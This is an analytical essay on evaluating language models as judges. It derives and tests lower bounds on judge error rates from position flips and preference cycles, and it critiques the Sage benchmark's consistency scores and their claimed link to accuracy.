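To see why, suppose we break the ties in the labels' ranking by putting each group of tied answers in an arbitrary order or its reverse, whichever agrees with more of the judge's verdicts on that group. The result is a strict ranking, so the judge disagrees with it at least F + 2S times. At most T of those disagreements are on tied pairs, because the chosen orders agree with at least half of the 2T verdicts on those pairs. The remaining disagreements, of which there are at least F + 2S − T, are on pairs with a clear winner, so they are errors.

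Accepting either winner when the label is a tie can greatly lower the bound. In the Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues studied, 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties, rising to 43% between different sizes of a model and 44% between versions of the same model. If a judge flips on 40% of pairs, half the flip rate is 20%, but the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 2.5% when 35% of the labels are ties and either winner is acceptable. With no limit on the number of ties, the minimum is zero, because a ranking could tie every answer and every verdict would then count as correct.

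### Labels that are wrong

When the annotators' labels contain mistakes, a judge has two error rates, one against the true preferences and one against the labels. If the true preferences fit a ranking, the bound holds for the first rate, regardless of labeling mistakes. A benchmark reports the second rate, which can fall below the bound.

Suppose the true ranking is A > B > C, but an annotator mistakenly labels C as better than A. A judge that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A has an error rate of zero against the labels and 33% against the true ranking. A judge that gets every pair right has an error rate of 33% against the labels.

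If m verdicts have a wrong label, then by the triangle inequality the number of recorded errors differs from the number of true errors by at most m, so a judge's recorded errors are at least b(J) − m. Flips are again an exception, because a flipped pair always produces a recorded error. The recorded label is the same in both orders, even when it is wrong.

Random mistakes in the labels usually make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose the judge is wrong on a share e of verdicts and the labels are wrong on a share n. If neither the judge nor the labels use ties, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, the recorded error rate is e + n − 2en. For example, a judge with a true error rate of 20% would have a recorded error rate of 26% if 10% of the labels were wrong.

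Mistakes that the labels and the judge share have the opposite effect, because a judge is scored as correct for repeating them. For most of the benchmark's 475 factuality prompts, Malik and colleagues had two language models independently rate each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and kept the label only if the models agreed. They also checked some examples by hand. If both models made the same error, a third model acting as the judge could easily make it too, and the benchmark would then record its verdict as correct.

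Human labels are noisy too. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates between human annotators of 66% in the AlpacaFarm dataset and 63% in MT-Bench. If two annotators choose between two options and make independent mistakes at the same rate, 66% agreement means each is wrong about 22% of the time. But this calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, and some are differences of opinion.

### Pairs without labels

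A contradiction can only force a recorded error if the pairs involved have labels. For every prompt outside its set of ties, RewardBench 2 marks one answer as best and three as rejected. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests judges on the benchmark, describes the same format and counts 1,763 such prompts. The labels settle only three of the six possible pairs, those that include the best answer, because they don't rank the rejected answers against one another.

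Suppose A is the best of four answers, A, X, Y and Z. A judge prefers A to each of the others, but also prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the answers have a true ranking, at least one of those last three verdicts is wrong, yet the benchmark records no errors.

If the judge instead prefers A to X, X to Y, and Y to A, the benchmark records an error in the last verdict, because A is the best answer. The same is true of any cycle through A, since it must include a verdict for a rejected answer over A.

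Someone who doesn't know which answer is best can still find a minimum for the recorded errors. It is the smallest number of comparisons that any one of the four answers fails to win, because the best answer is one of the four and the benchmark records an error exactly when that answer fails to win a comparison. The minimum is zero whenever some answer wins all its comparisons, no matter how much the remaining verdicts contradict each other.

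*Beyond Rubrics* also uses a benchmark with three chosen and three rejected answers per prompt, where the judge compares each chosen answer with each rejected one. These nine pairs can't form a cycle of three, but they can form a cycle of four. For example, chosen answer C1 could beat rejected answer R1, while R1 beats C2, C2 beats R2, and R2 beats C1. A rejected answer wins two of these comparisons, so the cycle contains two recorded errors.

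The contradictions and the labels must also be about the same answers. Feng and colleagues measured contradictions on six new answers they generated for each question, but RewardBench 2's labels are for the benchmark's own answers. A cycle among the new answers doesn't guarantee an error on the labeled ones, so any link between the two needs evidence.

### Labels without a single standard

Labels can form a cycle without any voting if the standard changes from pair to pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a dataset deliberately built this way from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The dataset uses sets of three answers in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A on the criterion used for that pair. A judge that followed the intended criterion each time would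 reproduce the cycle without making an error. The corrected bound covers this case because it doesn't depend on why the labels are cyclic.

The bound requires the labels to follow a single ordering, but the judge doesn't have to. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's cycles may come from mixing several orderings, each of them coherent. Even if this explains the judge's contradictions, any verdict that contradicts the labels' ordering is still an error, however well it fits another ordering.

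A harder problem arises when a pair has more than one defensible label. For example, if one answer is short and the other thorough, a reasonable person could prefer either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rating indeterminacy". Most benchmarks force raters to choose one option, but the paper proposes asking them for a "response set" of every option they consider reasonable.

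An indeterminate pair weakens the bound more than a tie does. Suppose A beats B and B beats C according to the labels, but either winner counts as correct between A and C. A judge that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A in both orders makes no errors, though the bound is two. A and C couldn't be tied in this example, because an answer that beats B can't be equal to one that loses to B. If there are U indeterminate pairs and the other labels fit a ranking, a judge that never declares ties makes at least F + 2S − 2U errors.

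Prompts with several acceptable answers seem to be common. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators rated the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of the prompts at least two annotators accepted more than one response. This suggests that a label naming a single winner often leaves out other responses the annotators would have accepted. The percentage isn't an estimate of U, since two acceptable answers can still differ in quality.

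Guerdan and colleagues tested whether the omission matters, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges they chose by agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges they chose using response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives a detailed example of people rating online comments for toxicity. The data merged "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters in that group would also have accepted "toxic".

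If the share was 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human raters on whether to block a comment 68% of the time, and Mistral Small agreed 52% of the time. If the share was 40%, Claude agreed 42% of the time and Mistral 100%. The recorded ratings and the judges' outputs were the same in both cases. These were ratings of single comments rather than pairwise verdicts, but forced choices between two answers can leave out the same information.

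### The human annotators in the Sage study

Feng and colleagues also measured how consistent people are, and the result shows why it matters whether everyone shares a standard. They recruited 20 graduate students to compare answers to a sample of 50 questions. Each question had six answers, which made 15 pairs and 30 verdicts. In the easy version the answers came from six models of clearly different ability, and in the hard version a single model wrote all six.

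| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| IPI (share of pairs with conflicting verdicts) | 0.145 | 0.332 |
| TOV (verdicts to change per question) | 2.239 | 6.523 |
| TOV as a share of 30 verdicts | 7.5% | 21.7% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences consistent. Their experiment can't establish this, because they gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators. They did this so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict, but it means IPI measures how often two people disagreed. Suppose one annotator judged every pair in the first order, another judged every pair in the second, and they ranked the answers in exactly opposite ways. IPI would be 1 and TOV would be 15, although neither person had contradicted themselves.

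Most of the human TOV comes from these disagreements. Each pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change, which accounts for about 2.2 of the 2.239 changes per question in the easy version and 5.0 of the 6.523 in the hard version. The remaining 1.5 changes in the hard version may come partly from cycles, but several people contributed to each question's verdicts, so those cycles could be instances of Condorcet's paradox.

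If each pair has one correct label for everyone, and those labels fit a ranking, at least 7.5% of the annotators' verdicts were wrong in the easy version and 21.7% in the hard one. If people can reasonably prefer different answers, the same data are compatible with no errors. To find out how often people contradict themselves, researchers would need to show each person the same pair in both orders, with enough time to forget the first verdict.

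## How far can the true error rate lie above the bound?

Even when the gold labels fit a ranking, the bound can be far below the error rate. A judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, so its bound is zero, but it is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the labels favor the longer answer in two parts of LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs with human labels. The share is 56% in the "Natural" part, so this judge would be wrong about 44% of the time. In the "Neighbor" part, where the worse answer is meant to look attractive, the share is only 13%, so the judge would be wrong about 87% of the time.

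A judge that always picks the first answer is the opposite case. Its bound and its error rate are both 50%, so the bound accounts for every error.

That only works if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Suppose a researcher shows each pair once, with A always before B and C, and B before C. The judge that always picks the first answer then prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. These verdicts fit the ranking A > B > C, so the bound is zero.

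*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes another judge with no contradictions. It puts the answers in a random order at the start of each run, and all its verdicts follow that order. On average half its verdicts are wrong, but only a second run would reveal a problem.

### Reversing every verdict

A judge that always picks the shorter answer also has a bound of zero. On the two parts of LLMBar, it would be wrong about 56% and 13% of the time, on exactly the pairs the other judge gets right.

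The same symmetry holds for any judge that never declares ties. Reversing all N of its verdicts leaves the bound, B, unchanged. Every flip is still a flip, and every cycle is still a cycle, though it runs the other way. If a ranking disagreed with d of the original verdicts, its reverse disagrees with d of the new ones, so the smallest number of disagreements is the same for both sets of verdicts.

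If the labels have no ties either, the reversed judge is wrong exactly where the original was right. It makes N − errors errors, and this number must also be at least B. So

B ≤ errors ≤ N − B,

or, with b for the bound as a share of verdicts,

b ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − b.

The error rate equals the bound b if the true ranking is the one nearest to the verdicts, and 1 − b if the true ranking is the reverse of that one. A perfectly consistent judge has b = 0, so its error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

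In the earlier example with five answers, the bound was 6 errors in 20 verdicts, so the true number is between 6 and 14. Every even number in that range is possible. The nearest ranking gives 6 errors and its reverse gives 14, and we can turn one into the other by swapping two neighboring answers at a time. Each swap changes the correct answer for one pair, which changes the number of errors by two if the pair is steady and by nothing if it flips. The number of errors must therefore pass through 8, 10 and 12.

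The range of possible error rates is wider for judges that contradict themselves less. When Zarei and colleagues made judges choose a winner, flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Based on flip rates alone, GPT-OSS-120b's error rate could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 26.5% to 73.5%.

Ruling out the upper half of these ranges requires the extra assumption that the judge does better than chance. Most people would assume this, and it's often reasonable, but it can fail on pairs chosen to mislead. The judge that always picks the longer answer, for example, does much worse than chance on the Neighbor pairs.

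Allowing ties breaks the symmetry between the minimum and maximum error rates. A judge that picks A in one order and declares a tie in the other is wrong both times if the label is B. Feng and colleagues allowed ties, so their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct prove a minimum error rate of 38% but not a maximum of 62%.

### Errors on steady pairs

Recall that without ties, the error rate is f/2 + w, where f is the flip rate and w is the share of pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders. Those pairs are all steady, so w is the share of steady pairs, 1 − f, times the error rate on them, c:

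error rate = f/2 + (1 − f)c.

Only c is unknown without labels, though a modest number of labels can estimate it.

A judge with a low flip rate can still have a high error rate, because c can differ so much between judges. Suppose one judge flips on 40% of pairs and is wrong on 5% of the rest. Its error rate is 20% + 3% = 23%. Another flips on only 10% of pairs but is wrong on 30% of the rest, so its error rate is 5% + 27% = 32%. The second judge makes more errors even though its bound is 5% and the first judge's is 20%.

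Cycles limit the range of c. In the five-answer example, eight pairs were steady and any ranking had to reverse at least two of them, so c was at least 25% and, by the symmetry above, at most 75%.

Many benchmarks report a related figure called consistent accuracy. As *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines it, a judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders. This equals (1 − f)(1 − c), so anyone who knows both the flip rate and the consistent accuracy can work out the error rate:

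error rate = 1 − consistent accuracy − f/2.

For example, a judge with a consistent accuracy of 60% and a flip rate of 30% has an error rate of 25%. Subtracting 60% from 100% would give 40%, because that counts both verdicts on a flipped pair as errors when one of them is right.

Xu and colleagues proved that c can't be estimated by fitting a statistical model of the judge's biases if the judge is biased toward some fixed feature of an answer, such as its length. They used a Bradley-Terry model with one bonus for long answers and another for the answer shown first. Suppose A is long, B is short, and the position bonus is zero. If A is better by 1 unit of strength and the judge has no length bias, it picks A 73% of the time and is wrong 27% of the time. If A is worse by 0.5 and the length bonus is 1.5, the total is still 1, so the judge still picks A 73% of the time, but it is now wrong 73%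 of the time.

We can make this trade for every answer at once by adding any amount to the strength of each long answer and subtracting it from the bonus. The predicted probabilities all stay the same, so more verdicts don't help separate strength from the bonus. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from four judge models, the largest with 6,320 comparisons. Changing the assumed length bias left the model's fit unchanged to four decimal places. Swapping the answers can measure position bias, though, because the same answer then appears both first and second.

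The researchers could measure the length bias by writing a short and a long version of each answer with the same content and having the judge compare them. Because the two versions are equally good, a systematic preference for one shows the bias. This method needs no gold labels, but it assumes that the extra words add nothing of value, and it measures only the biases that the researchers thought to test.

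### If errors were independent

We can infer much more about the error rate from inconsistency if we assume that errors are independent. Suppose every verdict is wrong with the same probability e, regardless of the other verdicts, and there are no ties.

A judge flips on a pair when exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. The first can be wrong and the second right, or the other way around, and each has probability e(1 − e). The expected flip rate is therefore

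f = 2e(1 − e).

For cycles, let the true ranking be A > B > C and consider one verdict on each pair. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A contains one error, so its probability is e(1 − e)². The cycle in the other direction contains two errors, and its probability is e²(1 − e). Adding them gives

chance of a cycle = e(1 − e) × ((1 − e) + e) = e(1 − e).

Pokharel and colleagues derive a more general formula in which the chance of an error depends on how far apart two items are. It reduces to this one when all three chances are equal.

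The next table compares the error rate with the average bound. The last column is a third of the cycle rate, because at least one of the three verdicts in a cycle must be wrong.

| Error rate | Flip rate | Cycle rate | Bound from flips | Bound from cycles, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 16% | 16% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 42% | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 8.3% |

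If the judge's true error rate is e, the bound from flips is e(1 − e), which is a fraction 1 − e of the true rate. The bound is therefore 90% of the true rate when the judge errs 10% of the time, but only half of it when the judge is guessing. Adding cycles among three answers raises the bound only slightly, from 16% to an average of 16.6% at an error rate of 20%.

We can also solve the first formula for e:

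e = (1 − √(1 − 2f)) / 2.

For a flip rate of 32%, the formula gives an error rate of either 20% or 80%, so here too we have to assume that the judge does better than chance to settle on 20%. Under the same assumption, GPT-OSS-120b's flip rate of 24% gives an error rate of about 14%, compared with a bound of 12%.

The 14% estimate, unlike the bound, can be too high. A judge with a flip rate of 42% would have an estimated error rate of 30%, but if it were right on every steady pair, its true error rate would be 21%. Position bias tends to make the estimate too high. A judge that leans toward the first answer is especially likely to be right in one order if it was wrong in the other, so its errors in the two orders aren't independent.

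Position bias can push the flip rate so high that the formula has no solution. Independent errors can't produce an expected flip rate above 50%, but DeepSeek-V3.1's was 53%, though with 1,200 pairs that excess is only about twice the standard error. Llama3-8B-Instruct is a clearer case, with verdicts that differed on 76.2% of pairs. Ties were a third option for this judge, and two independent verdicts drawn from the same three probabilities are expected to differ at most two-thirds of the time.

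Comparing flips with cycles also tests whether errors are independent and occur at a single rate, because the flip rate should then be twice the cycle rate. In the results of Liu and colleagues described earlier, Mistral-7B flipped on 40.1% of pairs of summaries, which implies cycles in about 20% of triples. A set of five summaries contains ten triples, so it would have two cycles on average. It can't have more than five, so at least 40% of sets would contain a cycle. Only 4.9% did, so the flips didn't come from independent errors at a single rate.

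A single error rate for all pairs is implausible, because some pairs are harder than others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites research showing that both flips and cycles are concentrated among close pairs. Suppose a judge is never wrong on half the pairs and wrong 40% of the time on the other half, with independent errors. Its error rate is 20%. Its flip rate is zero on the easy pairs and 48% on the hard ones, or 24% overall, so the formula again gives 14%. Variation in difficulty always lowers the estimate, because the flip rate equals 2e(1 − e), where e is now the average error rate, minus twice the variance of the error rate across pairs.

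Shared bias causes a much larger underestimate. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer on 30% of pairs, and in all of these the longer answer is worse. On the other 70% it makes independent errors 10% of the time. Its error rate is 30% + 7% = 37%. It flips only on the second group, at a rate of 18%, so its overall flip rate is 12.6%. For that flip rate, the formula gives an estimated error rate of 6.8%.

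Real judges can have biases this large. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of the Neighbor pairs, but the labels favored the longer answer in only 13%. The judge must therefore have wrongly preferred the longer answer in at least 27% of the pairs.

### A judge that tosses a coin

A judge that picks every winner by a fair coin toss has an error rate of 50% on average, as long as the labels contain no ties. Because we know this without seeing any labels, such a judge is a useful test of how much error the bound captures.

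Start with one verdict per pair. Three answers form a cycle a quarter of the time, and one of the three verdicts then has to change. The expected bound is

1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or 8.3%.

Four answers have six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of verdicts. Of these, 24 fit a ranking, one for each way of ordering four answers. Each of the other 40 can be made to fit by changing a single verdict. In the hardest of these cases, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A also beats C and B also beats D. The ranking A > B > C > D disagrees only with D's win over A. The expected bound is therefore

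40/64 × 1/6 = 5/48, or 10.4%.

With so few answers, most of a coin-tossing judge's errors go unproven. Showing the judge each pair in both orders raises the bound considerably, to 25%, because the judge will change its verdict on half the pairs on average. Also counting cycles among three answers raises the bound only to 26%.

With many answers, even one verdict per pair is enough to bring the bound close to 50%. The reason is that there are too few rankings for any of them to fit the coin tosses well. Let M be the number of pairs among n answers. A ranking chosen in advance will disagree with about half the verdicts, and the chance that it disagrees with fewer than a share 1/2 − t is at most e^(−2Mt²), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. There are n! rankings, so the chance that any of them does this well is at most

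n! × e^(−2Mt²).

The number of rankings grows quickly, but M grows roughly as n²/2, so the second factor shrinks faster. For any fixed t, the product approaches zero.

The 1965 proof by Erdős and Moon uses a count of this kind, which implies that nearly all large sets of random verdicts are almost as far from every ranking as possible. Joel Spencer later found how fast the bound approaches one half. As *Invertibility of digraphs and tournaments* (2022) summarizes his result, the largest possible minimum is half the number of pairs minus an amount proportional to n^(3/2), and random verdicts reach a minimum of this size with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

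Fernandez de la Vega's *On the maximum cardinality of a consistent set of arcs* (1983) improved on Spencer's work. Its theorem implies that the minimum is at least M/2 − 1.73n^(3/2), again with probability approaching 1. As a share of all pairs, that is roughly 3.5/√n below 50%, so halving the gap takes four times as many answers.

*Asymptotic Lower Bounds for the Feedback Arc Set Problem in Random Graphs* (Diamond, Kon and Raphael, 2024) gives more practical figures. Its theorem implies that the bound for 100 answers is virtually certain to be at least 28%. The paper also offers a simple, unproven formula that closely matches computer searches on random graphs. The formula gives an average bound of about 36% for 50 answers and 39% for 100. Few evaluations compare that many answers to one question.

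The bound also approaches the true error rate as the number of items, n, grows, if the judge is better than chance and its errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. *Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments* (Kunisky, Spielman and Yu, 2024) describes earlier work on this model, which found that, with high probability, the ranking nearest to the verdicts differs from the true one on a number of pairs that grows only in proportion to n. Counted in pairs, the bound is therefore below the number of errors by at most this many, by the triangle inequality. The total number of pairs grows as n², so the gap between the bound and the error rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

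For a judge with a 20% error rate and one verdict per pair, the expected bound is 5.3% for three answers and 7.1% for four, and it approaches 20% as more answers are added. But the theorem applies to any ranking from which the verdicts deviate at random, including a wrong one. If a judge ranks answers by length and departs from that ranking at random 5% of the time, its bound will approach 5% as more answers are added, however often its verdicts disagree with the labels.

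### Do cycles become rarer with more items?

Pokharel and colleagues studied how the cycle rate changes as the number of items grows. They tested three small open-weight models, from the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on four datasets. In three of them, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, the models judged which of two households seeking homeless services in St. Louis was more vulnerable. In the fourth, the models decided which of two emergency patients to see first, using records of 500 hospital visits. The researchers ran a random 40% of the possible comparisons and counted cycles among the triples for which they had all three verdicts.

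They summarized the results with Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest number possible. For large sets, that maximum is about a quarter of all triples, so the published coefficients correspond to cycle rates from about 1.8% of triples, for LLaMA on single adults, to 5.2%, for Qwen on families.

The researchers compared these results with a Bradley-Terry model in which the items are equally spaced in strength. In that model, the judge almost never misorders two items that are far apart in the ranking, so nearly all cycles involve three items close together. The number of such triples grows in proportion to the number of items, n, while the total number of triples grows as n³, so the cycle rate falls roughly as 1/n².

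The real cycle rates stayed about the same whether Pokharel and colleagues looked at 10%, 32.5%, 55% or 77.5% of the items. They conclude that the models' errors don't depend on the gap in rank in the way they would under the Bradley-Terry model.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the test. The researchers made the smaller sets by drawing items at random from the full set and reusing the existing verdicts. Choosing three items at random from a random subset is the same as choosing three at random from the full set, so the average cycle rate has to be about the same at every size. This would hold even if a Bradley-Terry model had produced all the verdicts.

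The predicted fall in the cycle rate comes from the equal spacing, because each new item extends the range of strengths. Ten times as many items cover a range about ten times as wide, so most pairs become easy to judge. If new items fall within the same range as the old ones, a Bradley-Terry model also predicts a constant cycle rate. That case seems closer to what happens when more systems answer the same question.

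The researchers also argue that an equally spaced model with a fixed gap would produce very few cycles among hundreds of items. Whether it would depends on the size of the gap, and they show that for any coefficient between 0 and 1, there is a gap that produces it.

Their simulations show that a low cycle rate can hide a much higher error rate. In one, 30 items are spaced 0.3 apart, and the simulated judge is wrong 43% of the time on neighbors and 5% of the time on items ten places apart. The coefficient of consistency is about 0.86, similar to those of the real models, which means that about 3.9% of triples are cycles. If every verdict had the same chance of being wrong, this cycle rate would imply an error rate of about 4%. The average error probability over all 435 pairs is actually 12%. The estimate is a third of the true rate even though the errors are independent and the judge has no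 bias.

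## What did the Sage study claim and measure?

Feng and colleagues designed Sage to score judges from their contradictions alone. They distrust human labels because annotators disagree with one another, miss errors in long answers, and favor answers that match their own false beliefs. Sage gives each judge one score for flips and another for all its contradictions together. Feng and colleagues base their claim about accuracy on a comparison of those scores with error rates on two labeled benchmarks.

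### Questions, answers and judges

Sage has 650 questions. Of these, 599 come with labels from RewardBench 2, in five categories: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, and focus (whether an answer stays on topic). The others come from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. (The study's reference list credits RewardBench 2 to a paper on a different, multilingual benchmark, but the categories are those of Malik and colleagues.)

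As in the human experiment, each question has six answers, which form 15 pairs, and each pair is judged twice. That makes 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in a full run. The prompt instructs the judge to give an explanation, then choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie, and to ignore the answers' order and length.

Six models, ranging from Gemini-2.5-Pro to the tiny Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote the easy answers, Sage-Easy. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all the hard ones, Sage-Hard. To check that Sage-Hard is harder, the researchers timed people as they compared answers. People averaged 7.3 minutes per comparison on Sage-Easy and 10.4 on Sage-Hard. In case the difficulty came from Gemini's writing style, the researchers also had Qwen3-235B write another hard set. The judge they tested had a flip rate of 38.6% on that set, compared with 38.8% on the original.

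The main experiment covers thirteen judges, all general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. Six are proprietary, including GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and seven have open weights.

### IPI and TOV

Let y(i, j) be the verdict when answer i comes first and answer j second. It is 1 if i wins, −1 if j wins and 0 for a tie. A judge that ignores the order gives opposite values when the answers swap places, so y(i, j) = −y(j, i). IPI is the share of pairs for which this fails:

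IPI = (number of pairs with y(i, j) ≠ −y(j, i)) / 15.

For TOV, take any weak order O of the six answers, and let p(i, j) be the verdict that O implies, coded in the same way. Then

TOV = the smallest value, over all weak orders O, of (number of verdicts with y(i, j) ≠ p(i, j)).

Feng and colleagues average both scores over the questions. The table gives the published scores for the best judge, a middling one and the two that came last on one of the sets. TOV is a count of verdicts, so the table also shows it as a percentage of the 30, calculated from the published score.

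| Judge | Easy: IPI | Easy: TOV | Easy: TOV / 30 | Hard: IPI | Hard: TOV | Hard: TOV / 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 1.091 | 3.6% | 0.250 | 4.079 | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.158 | 7.2% | 0.436 | 6.700 | 22.3% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.279 | 4.430 | 14.8% | 0.464 | 7.687 | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.221 | 3.410 | 11.4% | 0.573 | 8.869 | 29.6% |

If the correct labels for each question fit a weak order, at least 13.6% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts on Sage-Hard were wrong. This finding is substantial for a method that uses no labels, and unlike the rest of the study, it needs no further evidence.

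### The claimed link to accuracy

Feng and colleagues use the same logic as the proof given earlier to conclude that "TOV establishes a lower bound on the error rate". To support this claim, they measured each judge's error rate on the 599 labeled questions and calculated the Spearman correlation between the error rates and the Sage scores. They did the same for the adversarial part of LLMBar, using the Sage-Easy scores.

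| Benchmark supplying the error rate | Correlation with IPI | Correlation with TOV |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.890 | 0.879 |

From the last figure they conclude that Sage is "a robust proxy for judgment accuracy".

These correlations can support the proxy claim but not the bound, because a lower bound can hold whatever the correlation is. Suppose three judges have TOVs of 4, 6 and 8 and make 15, 12 and 9 errors, respectively, in the same 30 verdicts. The bound holds for every judge, yet the most consistent one makes the most errors and the correlation is −1. The bound follows from the definition of TOV, so it would hold even if Sage had failed both tests.

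### Different answers and a different task

Sage's contradictions and the RewardBench 2 labels concern different answers. The GitHub user plafle, who released the code for *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing LLM as a Judge?*, lists separate programs for running Sage-Easy and RewardBench 2.

The task is different too. In the prompt that Feng and colleagues used for RewardBench 2, the judge sees four answers at once and must pick the best, with no option to declare a tie. The error rate is the share of these four-way choices that the judge gets wrong, so it involves no pairwise verdicts.

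Published scores for Gemini-2.5-Pro show that TOV on Sage-Hard doesn't set a lower bound on the error rate on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues tested the model on that benchmark, and its accuracy implies error rates of 10.2% in mathematics and 11.9% in safety. On Sage-Hard, its TOV in the same categories works out at 12.2% and 14.8% of verdicts. Both exceed the corresponding error rates, which a valid lower bound can't do. The figures don't contradict each other, because they describe different answers and different tasks.

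Four-way choices also produce more errors than pairwise ones. Guessing is wrong 75% of the time with four answers and 50% with two. Suppose a judge has a 10% error rate when comparing the best answer with each of the three rejected answers, and its errors are independent. It will pick the best of four 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is an error rate of 27%. A Spearman correlation can still be high if the judges stay in the same order.

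LLMBar does test pairwise verdicts, though again on other questions and answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced the benchmark. In its adversarial part, each pair contains one answer that follows the instruction and one that looks better but doesn't follow it. For the Neighbor pairs, a weaker model answered the actual instruction, and the better-looking answer came from a stronger model or a person responding to a similar but different instruction. The researchers dropped a pair if most verdicts from a group of ChatGPT-based judges were correct, then checked the remaining pairs by hand.

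A judge misled by polish can pick the same wrong answer in both orders and so never contradict itself. A correlation of 0.8 with errors of this kind is therefore more impressive than it would be on pairs where judges mostly make random mistakes. It suggests that consistent judges have some other advantage.

### Two scores that are nearly one

IPI and TOV sound like separate pieces of evidence, one about single pairs and the other about the whole set of preferences. In practice they measure almost the same thing. Since every flipped pair forces at least one change,

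TOV ≥ 15 × IPI.

Dividing the right-hand side by the left gives the share of TOV that flips alone account for. Feng and colleagues don't report this share, but it can be calculated from their scores. Across the thirteen judges, it ranges from 94% to 99% on Sage-Easy and from 89% to 98% on Sage-Hard. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on Sage-Hard, flips force 3.75 of the 4.079 changes. A simple swap test would therefore have proved a minimum error rate of 12.5%, and searching for the nearest weak order raises it only to 13.6%. The search adds most for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose minimum rises from 23.0% to 25.9%.

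The remaining changes come from cycles, contradictions among ties, and flipped pairs on which the nearest weak order matches neither verdict. They make up a larger share of TOV in some categories. In the mathematics part of Sage-Hard, for example, flips account for only 79% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's TOV. One possible reason is that six solutions by the same model often reach the same result, so the judge declares many ties, and ties easily contradict one another.

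IPI and TOV rank the judges almost identically because the two scores differ so little. On Sage-Easy, the rankings differ only in the order of Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are adjacent in both. The Spearman correlation between the scores is 0.99 on Sage-Easy and 0.98 on Sage-Hard.

That one exchange may explain why IPI's correlation with error is 0.011 higher than TOV's on both benchmarks. With thirteen judges, swapping two neighbors in one ranking changes the correlation by this much if they are two places apart in the ranking by error rate. This explanation assumes that the RewardBench 2 comparison also used scores from Sage-Easy, which Feng and colleagues don't specify. Either way, the study's four figures should be counted as two correlations, one per benchmark, rather than four confirmations. TOV, the more elaborate score, didn't predict errors any better than IPI, which counts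 flips.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* also found that cycles add little. It tested six small judges on two collections of texts and recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed with the order of the two texts. In all 12 combinations of judge and collection, cycles without ties made up 0.0% of triples after rounding. Nearly all the contradictory triples had two ties and a win. Judges that flipped more often tended to produce more contradictions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.93.

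*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examined verdicts on summaries of 30 documents by eight systems. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of the transitivity checks failed, depending on the judge, and for every judge the median document had no failures. The researchers also computed the ranking of the systems that was closest to each judge's verdicts. For three of the four judges, this ranking matched human ratings of coherence no better than counting wins did.

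### How much can thirteen judges show?

A correlation based on thirteen judges is imprecise. Fisher's method gives a rough confidence interval by converting the correlation ρ to

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)),

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. For LLMBar and IPI, ρ is 0.802, so z is 1.10. With n = 13 the margin is 0.62, which gives a range for z of 0.48 to 1.72 and a 95% interval for the correlation of about 0.45 to 0.94. For RewardBench 2 and IPI, the interval is about 0.67 to 0.97.

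Feng and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, which is good evidence that the correlation isn't zero. The p-values don't show whether the correlation is moderate or very strong, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to replace labels with a consistency score.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the calculation treats the judges as independent. Nine of the thirteen belong to three families, Gemini, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. If models from one developer share training data and tendencies, the study has effectively tested fewer than thirteen judges.

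### Capability as a common cause

Stronger models tend to be better at most things, which may include ignoring the order of two answers and noticing which one is correct. Consistency and accuracy could then rise together because both depend on capability, even if neither affects the other. If capability correlates 0.9 with both, and nothing else connects them, then in a simple linear model consistency and accuracy will correlate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about what the study found on LLMBar.

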